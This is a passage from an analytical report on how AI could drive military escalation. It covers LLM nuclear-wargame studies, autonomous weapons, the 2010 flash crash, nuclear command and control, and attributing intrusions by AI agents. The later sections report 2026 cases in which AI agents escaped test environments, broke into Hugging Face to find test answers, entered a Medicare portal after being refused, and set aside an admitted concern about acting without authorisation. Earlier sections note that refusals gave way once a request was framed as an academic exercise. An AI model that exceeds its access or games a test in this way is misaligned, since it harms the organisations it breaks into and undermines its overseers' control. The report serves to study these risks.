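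The models' recommendations depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average, they recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States, the lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary, models in an earlier benchmark by Jensen's group were most aggressive when they represented the United States or Britain. The two findings are compatible if a country with strong conventional forces can act aggressively without resorting to nuclear threats.

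Jensen and colleagues do not call these differences bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The researchers read a small sample of answers closely, and a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But officials may also ask a model what a rival will do next. If the model treats North Korea as unusually ready to make nuclear threats, they may prepare for a more violent response than Pyongyang intends, and their preparations could help provoke one.

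The researchers also added sentences saying that the situation threatened the country's survival and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. These raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The sentences always appeared together, so their effects can't be separated.

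The language used can also change what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on the last move of a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons. In one version, that side was already certain to win without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English, but in none in Japanese. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%. When the prompt stayed in English but told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%.

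Telling a model to think before it answers is therefore not a safeguard in itself. Touchent's instruction to reason in English made launches more likely, while Elbaum and Panter's instruction to think about de-escalation made violence less likely. The subject a model is told to think about, and apparently the language it reasons in, can matter more than whether it thinks before answering.

### From the game to a real crisis

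GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its results show how much depends on the test:

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power without a deadline | Reached the level of nuclear use in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power with a deadline | Reached that level in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country by picking one of five options | Nuclear use in fewer than 2% of escalation answers |
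| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a game that a launch always wins | Launch in 93% to 100% of runs |

No sensible adjustment for the different measures would turn 2% into 93%, even though a game offers many more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question does. GPT-5.2 has no single rate of recommending nuclear war, and any rate quoted in a headline mostly reflects the experiment that produced it.

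Touchent deliberately made launching the best move. The prompt stated that the leadership expected to win and that there could be no retaliation, and it did not mention civilians. A model that launches under these rules has played the game correctly. The test is useful for finding out which models hold back anyway, but it is poor evidence of what they would advise a government whose cities were at risk.

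Payne's scenarios also pushed the models toward escalation. In one, the models were told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that survival required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini reached all-out war on the fourth turn of one game with that scenario. In another, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, because its intelligence had "significant gaps" and acting on it might cause the war it was trying to avoid. This was better advice than the American officials in the ship case seem to have had before their aircraft took off.

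Role-play may have added to the violence. Payne's prompts described one leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and the boasts about unpredictability in Gemini's output may partly echo that description. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is a good argument against the roles explaining the differences between models, but it doesn't rule out that the Cold War setting made all three more aggressive.

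Presenting the crisis as a game can also remove a safeguard. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but they all answered once he called the task an academic exercise. A military planner running an exercise might describe the decision the same way, without meaning to get around a refusal. Because Touchent's results come from the reworded prompt, they are limited evidence of how models respond to a direct request.

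Making models choose from fixed options may hide better advice. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their prompts with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed cooperation with conditions. The main test had recorded such caution as a yes or no. The fixed options seem to have distorted the escalation answers less, although a real adviser could also suggest a private message to the other side or ask for more information.

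A different experimental design can make models look peaceful. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) describes 60 runs of a game based on the Cuban missile crisis, in which models played the leaders and a standard game-theory procedure selected the best sequence of moves. 93% of the sequences ended in de-escalation. But because no sequence could be longer than four moves and the purpose was to reproduce a crisis that had ended peacefully, this result is no better as a forecast than the nuclear wars in Payne's study.

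Little is known about how people would play the same games. Payne calls his models' rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But his models were playing a game, and human players who know that nobody will die might also use nuclear weapons more readily than real leaders would. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers and want future researchers to do so. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' moves in a simulated crisis over Greenland with real territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015.

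None of these studies tests the strongest models now available, either. The Claude model in Payne's tournament dates from May 2025. Newer models might be more restrained, but the studies give no reason to count on it. In Touchent's test, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when its side was level or ahead, but launched in 90% of runs when it was losing.

### Advice that changes when you ask again

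Payne's models commanded their countries, whereas a decision-support system only advises. Most nuclear-armed states have also pledged to keep people in control of nuclear use. An official would probably reject a recommendation to bomb a capital. Advice to issue a threat or board a ship is more dangerous, because officials already consider such steps and automation bias may discourage them from questioning the advice. None of these experiments measured whether a model's advice changes what people decide.

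The instability would matter even with a careful official in charge. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an official who asks once probably won't see that recommendation, but one who asks five times has about a 67% chance of seeing it at least once. An official who already wants to make a threat can keep asking until the model recommends one, then present that answer to colleagues as independent advice. Colleagues who saw all the answers, including those to differently worded questions, would at least know how little weight to give the recommendation.

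## What happens when armed machines react faster than people?

An official can ignore a language model's advice, but some weapons detect a threat and fire at it within seconds, which leaves no time for a person to overrule them. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that navies have carried on ships for decades, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without a human order. A missile flying just above the waves may be less than a minute away when the ship's radar first detects it.

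*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) describes a common way of sorting such weapons, which comes from Human Rights Watch. With a human "in the loop", people select the targets and order the attack. With a human "on the loop", the machine does both while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the machine does both unsupervised. The second category is broad, since it would include a weapon whose supervisor has two seconds to object, which is hardly enough time to stop an attack.

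"Unmanned" means only that nobody is aboard, so a drone is unmanned even if a pilot in Nevada fires its missiles. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, American planners trying to offset China's military production increasingly favour unmanned systems that are cheap and quick to build. More such systems near Taiwan would mean more encounters between machines, but those machines would not necessarily be able to fire without an order.

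### Two defences that set each other off

Suppose states A and B patrol a disputed strait. A has programmed a warship's defences to shoot down any aircraft that dives toward the ship. B has programmed a coastal battery to fire at any launcher that destroys one of B's aircraft. Both systems have passed their tests.

1. At 0 seconds, B's surveillance drone hits turbulence and dives. The ship's radar registers an object closing fast.
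2. At 3 seconds, the ship fires a missile, which destroys the drone.
3. At 15 seconds, the battery's computer has traced the missile to the ship, and the battery fires two missiles of its own.
4. At 50 seconds, the ship has shot down one of them and the other hits.
5. A minute or two later, officers on both sides work out that something has happened. By then some of A's sailors are dead.

Neither system malfunctioned. Each side has an accurate record of the other shooting at it, so an honest investigation in each capital could confirm that the other country attacked. The escalation was accidental because no leader ordered either shot, although somebody approved both rules.

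The exchange became deadly at the third step, because B let its battery fire at the source of an attack. A gun like the Phalanx shoots at the incoming object instead, so two such guns facing each other would seldom hurt anyone. Pausing for a human check would have been least risky at the third step, since nothing was flying toward the battery at the time.

Whether such an exchange dies out depends on how strongly each side answers. If A fires *a* shots for every shot it receives, and B fires *b*, then each full round multiplies the shooting by *a* × *b*. If both fire 1.2 shots for every one received, the shooting grows about sixfold in five rounds. If A fires 1.5 and B only 0.6, it shrinks by a tenth each round. One restrained side can therefore end the exchange without any agreement, provided it will accept more fire than it returns. (Real launchers also run out of missiles.)

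### The flash crash of May 2010

Nobody has publicly documented a battle that began this way, so researchers often use an example from finance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, with another regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's summary.

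Investors were already nervous about European debt when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the firm had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts using a mixture of manual trading and more cautious programs.

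High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell at great speed, were probably among the first buyers. Their programs normally avoid holding many contracts for long, so they soon resold the contracts, often to one another.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The futures price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
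| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stops futures trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and then rise |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The 9% rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of willing buyers. But when computers passed 27,000 contracts back and forth, the rule required about 2,430 more sales, although hardly anyone wanted to keep what they bought. Each program was following an ordinary rule, and the others used its trades in their calculations.

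The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. The crash therefore came from the program's interaction with other traders, and a five-second pause was enough to end the worst of it in the futures market. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, though it owns the exchange and has an interest in presenting the pause as effective.

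The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Brown, Gould and Hamilton, argues that military AI systems could escalate in the same way. It says the Dow Jones index fell by over 9% in five minutes. That exaggerates the speed, but the comparison works just as well with the figure in the official report, which says the main indices were already down more than 4% before they suddenly lost another 5% to 6%.

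### Nobody can halt both armies

The exchange could stop every trader at once, but no authority can do that to two rival armed forces, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the harm could also be undone because trades, unlike missile strikes, can be cancelled. After the market closed, the exchanges and an industry regulator cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, including some at a penny and some at $100,000.

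A pause by one side alone can make things worse. At about 2:45, many firms' trading systems stopped automatically so that people could check what was going on. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed buyers from the market, and some shares collapsed in price while the index was already recovering. A warship that paused its defences during an attack would be much worse off than those firms.

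After the crash, regulators introduced a five-minute halt in any stock whose price moves 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Brown and colleagues want a treaty that would build a similar mechanism into military AI. The software would measure escalation by, for example, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use, then pause offensive action while leaving sensors on. They concede that an aggressor might exploit the pause. A state that had just seized an island, for example, would benefit from a halt. Each side would also have to trust software it could not inspect.

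Market crashes also limit themselves, because somebody will buy a good share when its price falls to a penny. In a military crisis, the nearest equivalent is leaders' fear of war, which cannot help until they know that their forces are shooting.

Brown and colleagues expect military AI to escalate partly because its designers will build it to win. They compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. CLAWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, uses the same game, along with a scenario exercise, to argue that autonomous weapons push states toward escalation. But escalation is built into the prisoner's dilemma, and many crises are less bleak. Suppose each side assigns a value of 4 to mutual restraint, 3 to striking a restrained rival, 2 to mutual attack, and 1 to holding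 back while the rival strikes. Restraint is then the better choice whenever a side thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back. A false sensor alert is dangerous in such a crisis because it can convince a side that its rival will probably attack.

### Signalling with the autonomy switch

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, used a wargame with human players to explore these problems. The game was set in a future where China is the dominant power in its region, according to *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), a RAND interview with Wong. The scenario also included the United States, Japan and South Korea. The players' forces included AI and autonomous systems, and the players could change how much autonomy these systems had.

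They used those settings to signal resolve. The logic resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and one visibly throws away the steering wheel so that the other has to swerve. A commander who lets the machines fire on their own has given up some of the ability to back down, but the other side can't see a software setting. An announcement could be a bluff, and the most convincing proof would be to let the machines shoot.

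The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially attempts to calm things down. For example, a captain might slow the ship and turn away to show peaceful intent. Another captain would probably understand, but a targeting program that uses only distance and speed might still classify the ship as a threat.

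RAND calls the study exploratory. A single game can show that speed may cause escalation, but not how often it would, and the players' choices may partly reflect the novelty of the machines. The wargame also suggested that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones, although replacing manned systems with unmanned ones did not necessarily look like a weaker promise to defend an ally. Experiments on how people respond to losing a drone help explain why having a crew on board might matter.

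### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, split 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them an imaginary crisis in which a country called Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four randomly chosen teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

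None of the four drone teams proposed a military strike, while all three crewed-aircraft teams did. Seven teams is a tiny sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams would have proposed strikes anyway, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that all three would have been in the crewed group.

The players' discussions suggest why. Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the three teams that had lost a crew planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. In a separate survey of 158 American officers, respondents also favoured milder retaliation for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

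Two real shootdowns fit the pattern of states responding less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Moscow publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The jet was also the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months, so the crew may not explain the whole difference.

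This is good evidence that putting fewer people at risk can reduce the pressure to strike back, but it has limits, which Lin-Greenberg partly acknowledges. The players were American, faced no live opponent and had lost an old, cheap aircraft. They also worried more about looking weak than he had expected. One drone team threatened to use force if it happened again, and planned to escort later drones with fighter jets, which would put crews back in danger.

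Restraint after a loss can also invite more losses. In another of his wargames, Lin-Greenberg found players more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft. The Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution* describes a later talk in which he argued that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations, so conflicts become more frequent but generally less intense. Nobody has measured how much drones change the number of shootdowns or the chance that each one escalates. If drones tripled the number and halved the chance, the total risk of escalation would rise by 50%. If they tripled the number but cut the chance to a fifth, the total risk would fall by 40%.

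All of these players had time to decide that a drone was not worth a war, but B's battery in the strait would have fired at the ship before anyone could decide. Using uncrewed aircraft may calm a crisis, but most of that benefit is lost if software also decides how to respond.

### When robots make war cheaper

Leaders may also attack deliberately because machines have made war look more attractive. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It argues that autonomous weapons might make war more likely by improving an attacker's chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting or increasing the political benefits. None of these effects is certain, but each would give America's competitors somewhat more reason to use force.

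In Fearon's bargaining model, if robots halve both sides' losses from fighting in the earlier example, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. The two sides can still agree, but a smaller mistake about who would win is now enough to prevent a deal. If robots instead improve A's chance of winning, and both sides recognise this, the range moves in A's favour. If B doubts that A's new machines work, A again faces the problem of proving its strength without revealing secrets.

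The dissertation recommends that the United States use the technology to improve its own chance of success and make mobilisation cheaper, so that rivals believe its promises to intervene. This advice depends on the model's assumption that governments weigh likely gains and losses before they fight, which makes the model a poor guide to the accidental exchange in the strait.

The author also tested Russian public support for a hypothetical intervention. Using robotic weapons made no significant difference to support, while moral arguments had the most influence. This is some reason to doubt that robots would make a war much more popular at home, although people may respond differently to a real war.

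### AI in nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. AI could do several jobs in this system without any authority to launch. It could compare satellite and radar data to tell a missile from a harmless reflection; confusing the two caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Analysts could use it to search images for mobile launchers. It could also find working routes for messages when an attack has cut some of the links, and detect intruders in the networks. But if a cyber defence program wrongly flags a warning station as compromised and disconnects it, officials may lose the station's data in the middle of a crisis and suspect that an attack has begun.

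Better sensing could give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officials need 12 minutes to confirm the warning, and a launch order takes 8 minutes to carry out. The leader has 10 minutes to decide. Software that cuts confirmation to 6 minutes gives the leader 16. But leaders keep the extra time only if the government reserves it for deliberation, and a rival with faster missiles or better targeting could eliminate it.

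*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three workshops that RAND held with nuclear and AI specialists in 2017. An effective AI adviser could reduce human error and make miscalculation less likely, but many participants worried that an enemy could hack it, corrupt its training data or feed it misleading inputs. Participants disagreed about whether AI would ever be able to find all of a rival's nuclear launchers. Geist and Lohn point out that even if it can't, a state that believes its launchers are exposed may prepare to fire them sooner, so a tracking system that almost works could be more dangerous than one that already works.

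The workshops took place before today's language models existed, and later work has not settled the matter. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study for the British government, still found "deep uncertainty" about AI's effects.

Keeping a human in charge of launching weapons does not ensure that the human has enough time to decide. Brown and colleagues imagine an AI system warning that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land that joins Poland to Lithuania. With only minutes to respond and no time to verify the report, a commander may approve whatever the system proposes. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange after a "flash war", although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. The story is not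 evidence that this would happen, but it shows how people could give every nuclear order themselves while reacting to events they do not understand.

Partly automating retaliation can reduce the pressure to decide quickly. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to pass the authority to retaliate to a few officers in a deep bunker if Moscow had activated it, sensors had detected nuclear explosions, and contact with the leadership had failed. Leaders who trusted it had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because retaliation would still be possible if they died. But the officers on duty would then have had to make the final decision, with nobody left to ask whether the sensors were right.

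## Could a break-in by an AI agent be taken for a state's attack?

The victim of a computer break-in often doesn't know who is behind it, whereas each side in the imagined clash in the strait knew whose missile had hit it. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations although nobody had told them to, much like the shipping firm's agent in the first section. None of these cases is known to have caused a confrontation between states, but they give some idea of how much a victim can find out about such an intruder, and how quickly.

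### The break-ins of 2026

| Case | What the agents reached | Who brought it to light | Time until disclosure | Official reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | Public and non-public files on a health statistics site | OpenAI, in a review on 11 August | 84 days until OpenAI told Australia | Protest to OpenAI, a taskforce and a forensic investigation |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Internal datasets and credentials | Hugging Face | Victim's statement on 16 July, OpenAI's on 21 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement; no known diplomatic dispute |
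| Anthropic's tests, from April | Three organisations | Anthropic | Up to four months, until 30 July | No known diplomatic dispute |
| US government websites, summer | Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) data; a reported failed attempt at the Education Department | OpenAI and the AI security firm Transluce | Public on 25 September, weeks after OpenAI began telling the agencies | The agencies reported no sign of harm or access to private data |

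Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to an internal test of hacking skill, which they were taking with some safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later described such behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

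Hugging Face detected the intrusion quickly but could not identify the culprit. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system and said the company did not know which model powered it.

OpenAI did not at first know who was behind the break-in either. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. A security alert prompted an investigation on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked. If a foreign government had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether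 its systems were behind the break-in, the company could have denied it in good faith.

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. The Medicare portal refused it some information, and it got in anyway. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach after 54 days and took another 30 to report it, in an email to a public mailbox. The agency that runs the portal told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence service, five days after that. The government's systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation will examine why.

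Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the break-in in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern". His deputy, Richard Marles, was calmer, calling the impact "relatively minor" and the agents' contacts with three other Australian sites "entirely normal" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

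The Australian government was angry with a company, not with the United States. That is reassuring, but the circumstances were about as favourable as they could be. Australia is an American ally, no patient records appear to have been touched, and the company that caused the break-in told the government about it, so officials never had to guess who was responsible. Hugging Face spent at least four days without knowing who was responsible for its own break-in, from its statement of 16 July until OpenAI made the connection.

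The breaches by Anthropic's models also happened during tests, which the company had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The American cases were milder. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* describes an agent that used login details it had found online to read public Census data, and others that posted public SEC information on a forum. Transluce believes another agent tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights website, and OpenAI was still investigating that case. DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026) reports that former officials had warned in August that agents might unintentionally intrude on government systems.

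SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) quotes Altman as calling the company's review "extensive and ongoing", so more cases may emerge. Some may never be traced to a culprit. Transluce also found suspicious agent activity on sites linked to the US Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but could not establish whether OpenAI's agents were responsible, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*.

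### When people give the orders

A state can also use agents to break into computers on purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it called GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's Claude model against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

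Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Outside researchers complained that the company had published too little technical evidence for them to check this. If Anthropic is right, GTG-1002 was ordinary espionage with far fewer spies, and so a case of misuse. The differences from the Hugging Face case lie mostly in facts that a victim cannot see from its own computers:

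| Question | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Agents entered several organisations' systems and took data | Agents entered a company's systems and took data |
| Who ran the agents? | A group that Anthropic linked to China | OpenAI |
| Did a state order it? | Yes, in Anthropic's judgement | There is no evidence that one did |
| What was it for? | Spying | Passing a test |

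### From traces to intent

Investigators trying to attribute a break-in usually start with technical traces, such as network addresses, stolen passwords and the commands an intruder ran. AI can greatly speed up this work. Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and completed in hours a reconstruction that would usually have taken days. But a complete account of a break-in may still not identify the intruder. An agent can also work all night and write in any language, which removes some of the clues a human team might leave, such as keeping Moscow office hours or writing comments in Korean.

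Investigators then have to identify the operator, the person or organisation running the agent. This often depends on records held by a cloud company or an AI developer, which may be in the country under suspicion. The model's country of origin is a poor guide to the operator's. GTG-1002 used an American model, and anyone can download a Chinese model if its developer has released it.

Even identifying the country behind a break-in can be hard. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders got into hundreds of American military and government computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been coaching them.

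Investigators then have to decide whether a government directed the operator. They may look for payments, shared staff or intercepted orders. This is difficult when the operator is a large AI company, because it may have real ties to its government. A Chinese investigator who traced a break-in to an American AI company would know that the Pentagon had ordered its staff to use models from leading American companies. In a crisis, the investigator might mistake those ties for proof that someone in Washington had ordered the break-in.

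Intent is the last thing investigators establish, and the hardest. Spies and saboteurs may need the same access to a power company's network, so even if investigators correctly identify the government behind a break-in, it might only have been gathering information. If an AI agent strayed from its task, the best evidence of intent is the operator's log of the task the agent was given and the reasoning the model wrote while working on it.

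Those logs can be ambiguous too. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI models may not have considered their behaviour cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But in the logs OpenAI released in August, an agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then set that concern aside to pursue its goal. That agent had some awareness of the rules, although nothing suggests that it was working for a government.

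### Why origin stopped being a clue to intent

Before AI agents, officials could treat an attack's skill as evidence that a government was behind it. A break-in that used several unknown software flaws took experts weeks of work, and whoever paid them and chose the target was often a government. This inference fails when an agent acts without orders. The Hugging Face intrusion used flaws that the software's makers had not known about, yet nobody at OpenAI had chosen the target.

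Suppose a country suffers ten expert break-ins a year from a rival's territory, and the rival's government ordered nine of them. Officials who always blame that government are right 90% of the time. If stray AI agents from the rival's companies add five more break-ins, the same officials are right only 60% of the time. These numbers are invented, but officials trained before AI agents existed could easily go on assuming they are right 90% of the time.

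The choice of target also becomes less revealing. The Medicare agent went to a health portal because its question was about health spending. If the question had been about the cost of submarines, an equally persistent agent might have got into a defence ministry's systems, and officials there would naturally have suspected espionage.

The accused government would struggle to correct the mistake, because a guilty government would also deny the attack and could now blame a runaway agent. An innocent company could publish its logs, but a hostile government would suspect they were forged, and full logs could expose trade secrets or software flaws that others might exploit.

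Outside investigators can help if they have enough access. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident but had limited their work to the events of 7 to 13 July. The limit may have been a sensible way to get a report out quickly, but a rival government would want to know what happened outside those dates.

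### A private company's agent in international law

The International Law Commission's *Articles on State Responsibility* (2001) set out the main rules for when a state is responsible under international law. The Commission is a United Nations body. A state is responsible for its own agencies and for private actors who exercise governmental powers or act under its instructions, direction or control. It also becomes responsible for private actors' conduct if it adopts that conduct as its own. It is not automatically responsible for everything its companies do.

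The International Court of Justice set a demanding test of control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Although the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses, because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in which they committed them. By that standard, a company's failed experiment would not count as an American attack just because the company sells software to the Pentagon.

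If a government ran the agent itself, the answer would probably be different. The commission's rules make a state responsible for its officials even when they exceed their orders. The rules were written with people in mind, but a defence ministry could hardly escape responsibility by showing that nobody had told its agent to break in.

A state may also have to stop harm that it did not cause. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines that it must have known were in its waters. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, applies a similar duty of "due diligence" to computer networks. Britain and the United States do not accept that this duty is binding in cyberspace yet. Even if it is, it depends on the state's knowledge of the harm, and a government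 cannot be expected to stop a break-in that the company itself has not noticed.

The victim state's remedies depend on these findings. The victim may respond to another state's unlawful act with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal and must not involve force. If it blames the wrong state, its countermeasures may be unlawful. If a private company is responsible, the victim can sue the company in domestic courts, bring criminal charges or ban its products.

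Article 51 of the United Nations Charter allows force in self-defence only against an "armed attack". Lawyers generally judge whether a cyber operation qualifies by its scale and effects. Copying files from a statistics portal falls far short, but an agent that cut off a city's power and killed hospital patients might qualify. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought the attacker's intent irrelevant, so in their view an accident could count as an armed attack.

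Bombing the data centre might still be unlawful for the victim. Force has to be necessary, and it would not be if the host government could order the company to switch the agent off. Once the agent has stopped, a strike looks more like punishment than defence. States also disagree about whether they may use force against private attackers abroad when no government is behind them. The United States claims this right where the host state is "unwilling or unable" to act.

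The law can also be strict about proof. After a mine damaged an American frigate in 1988, US forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. The International Court of Justice found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and rejected the American claim of self-defence. But the judgment came in 2003, 15 years after the mine strike, so the law gave careful officials a reason to wait but could not force others to.

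### Officials face an unknown attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a RAND exercise relevant to how officials might behave during the days before they know who is responsible. About 50 people took part in all. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were government staff and the rest were analysts. They played the president's most senior national security advisers in a two-hour meeting.

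The exercise began after a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. After participants discussed what to recommend, the exercise moved forward a week, and they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

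The advice depended on whom participants blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

Participants thought these responses were incompatible. Washington could not easily mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for deep cooperation on computer security. If it guessed wrong, it would antagonise the government whose help it needed most. Fear of further attacks also pushed participants toward more aggressive and preventive measures, even though they did not know whom to target.

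They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted ways to tell an accident from an intentional attack, and a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue agents. The United States announced an AI-incident channel with China in September 2026.

The exercise is good evidence that informed Americans would disagree about attribution, but it cannot show how often they would choose war. Smith and colleagues do not report how many participants favoured force, and nobody played the Chinese government. The scenario was also far more violent than any of the 2026 cases. It was unrealistically easy in one respect, since participants received a reliable answer after a week, whereas Australia's government took 84 days even to learn that it had been attacked.

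A Taiwan crisis would be a much worse time for an unexplained break-in. *Red Kraken*, from CSIS, the Washington institute where Jensen works, describes an exercise in which members of two congressional committees faced an AI agent playing Beijing during a Chinese quarantine of the island. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The players knew that Beijing was their opponent, so the exercise did not test how they would respond to a stray agent. But if American intelligence had already detected preparations for a cyberattack, as it had in the scenario, few officials would first suspect a stray agent from a software test in California.

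### Cyberattacks have seldom led to bombs

States have broken into one another's computers for decades and have almost never responded with military force. This is the strongest reason to doubt that an AI agent's break-in would lead to armed conflict. Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and colleagues catalogued more than 250 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Most drew a mild response or no publicly known response.

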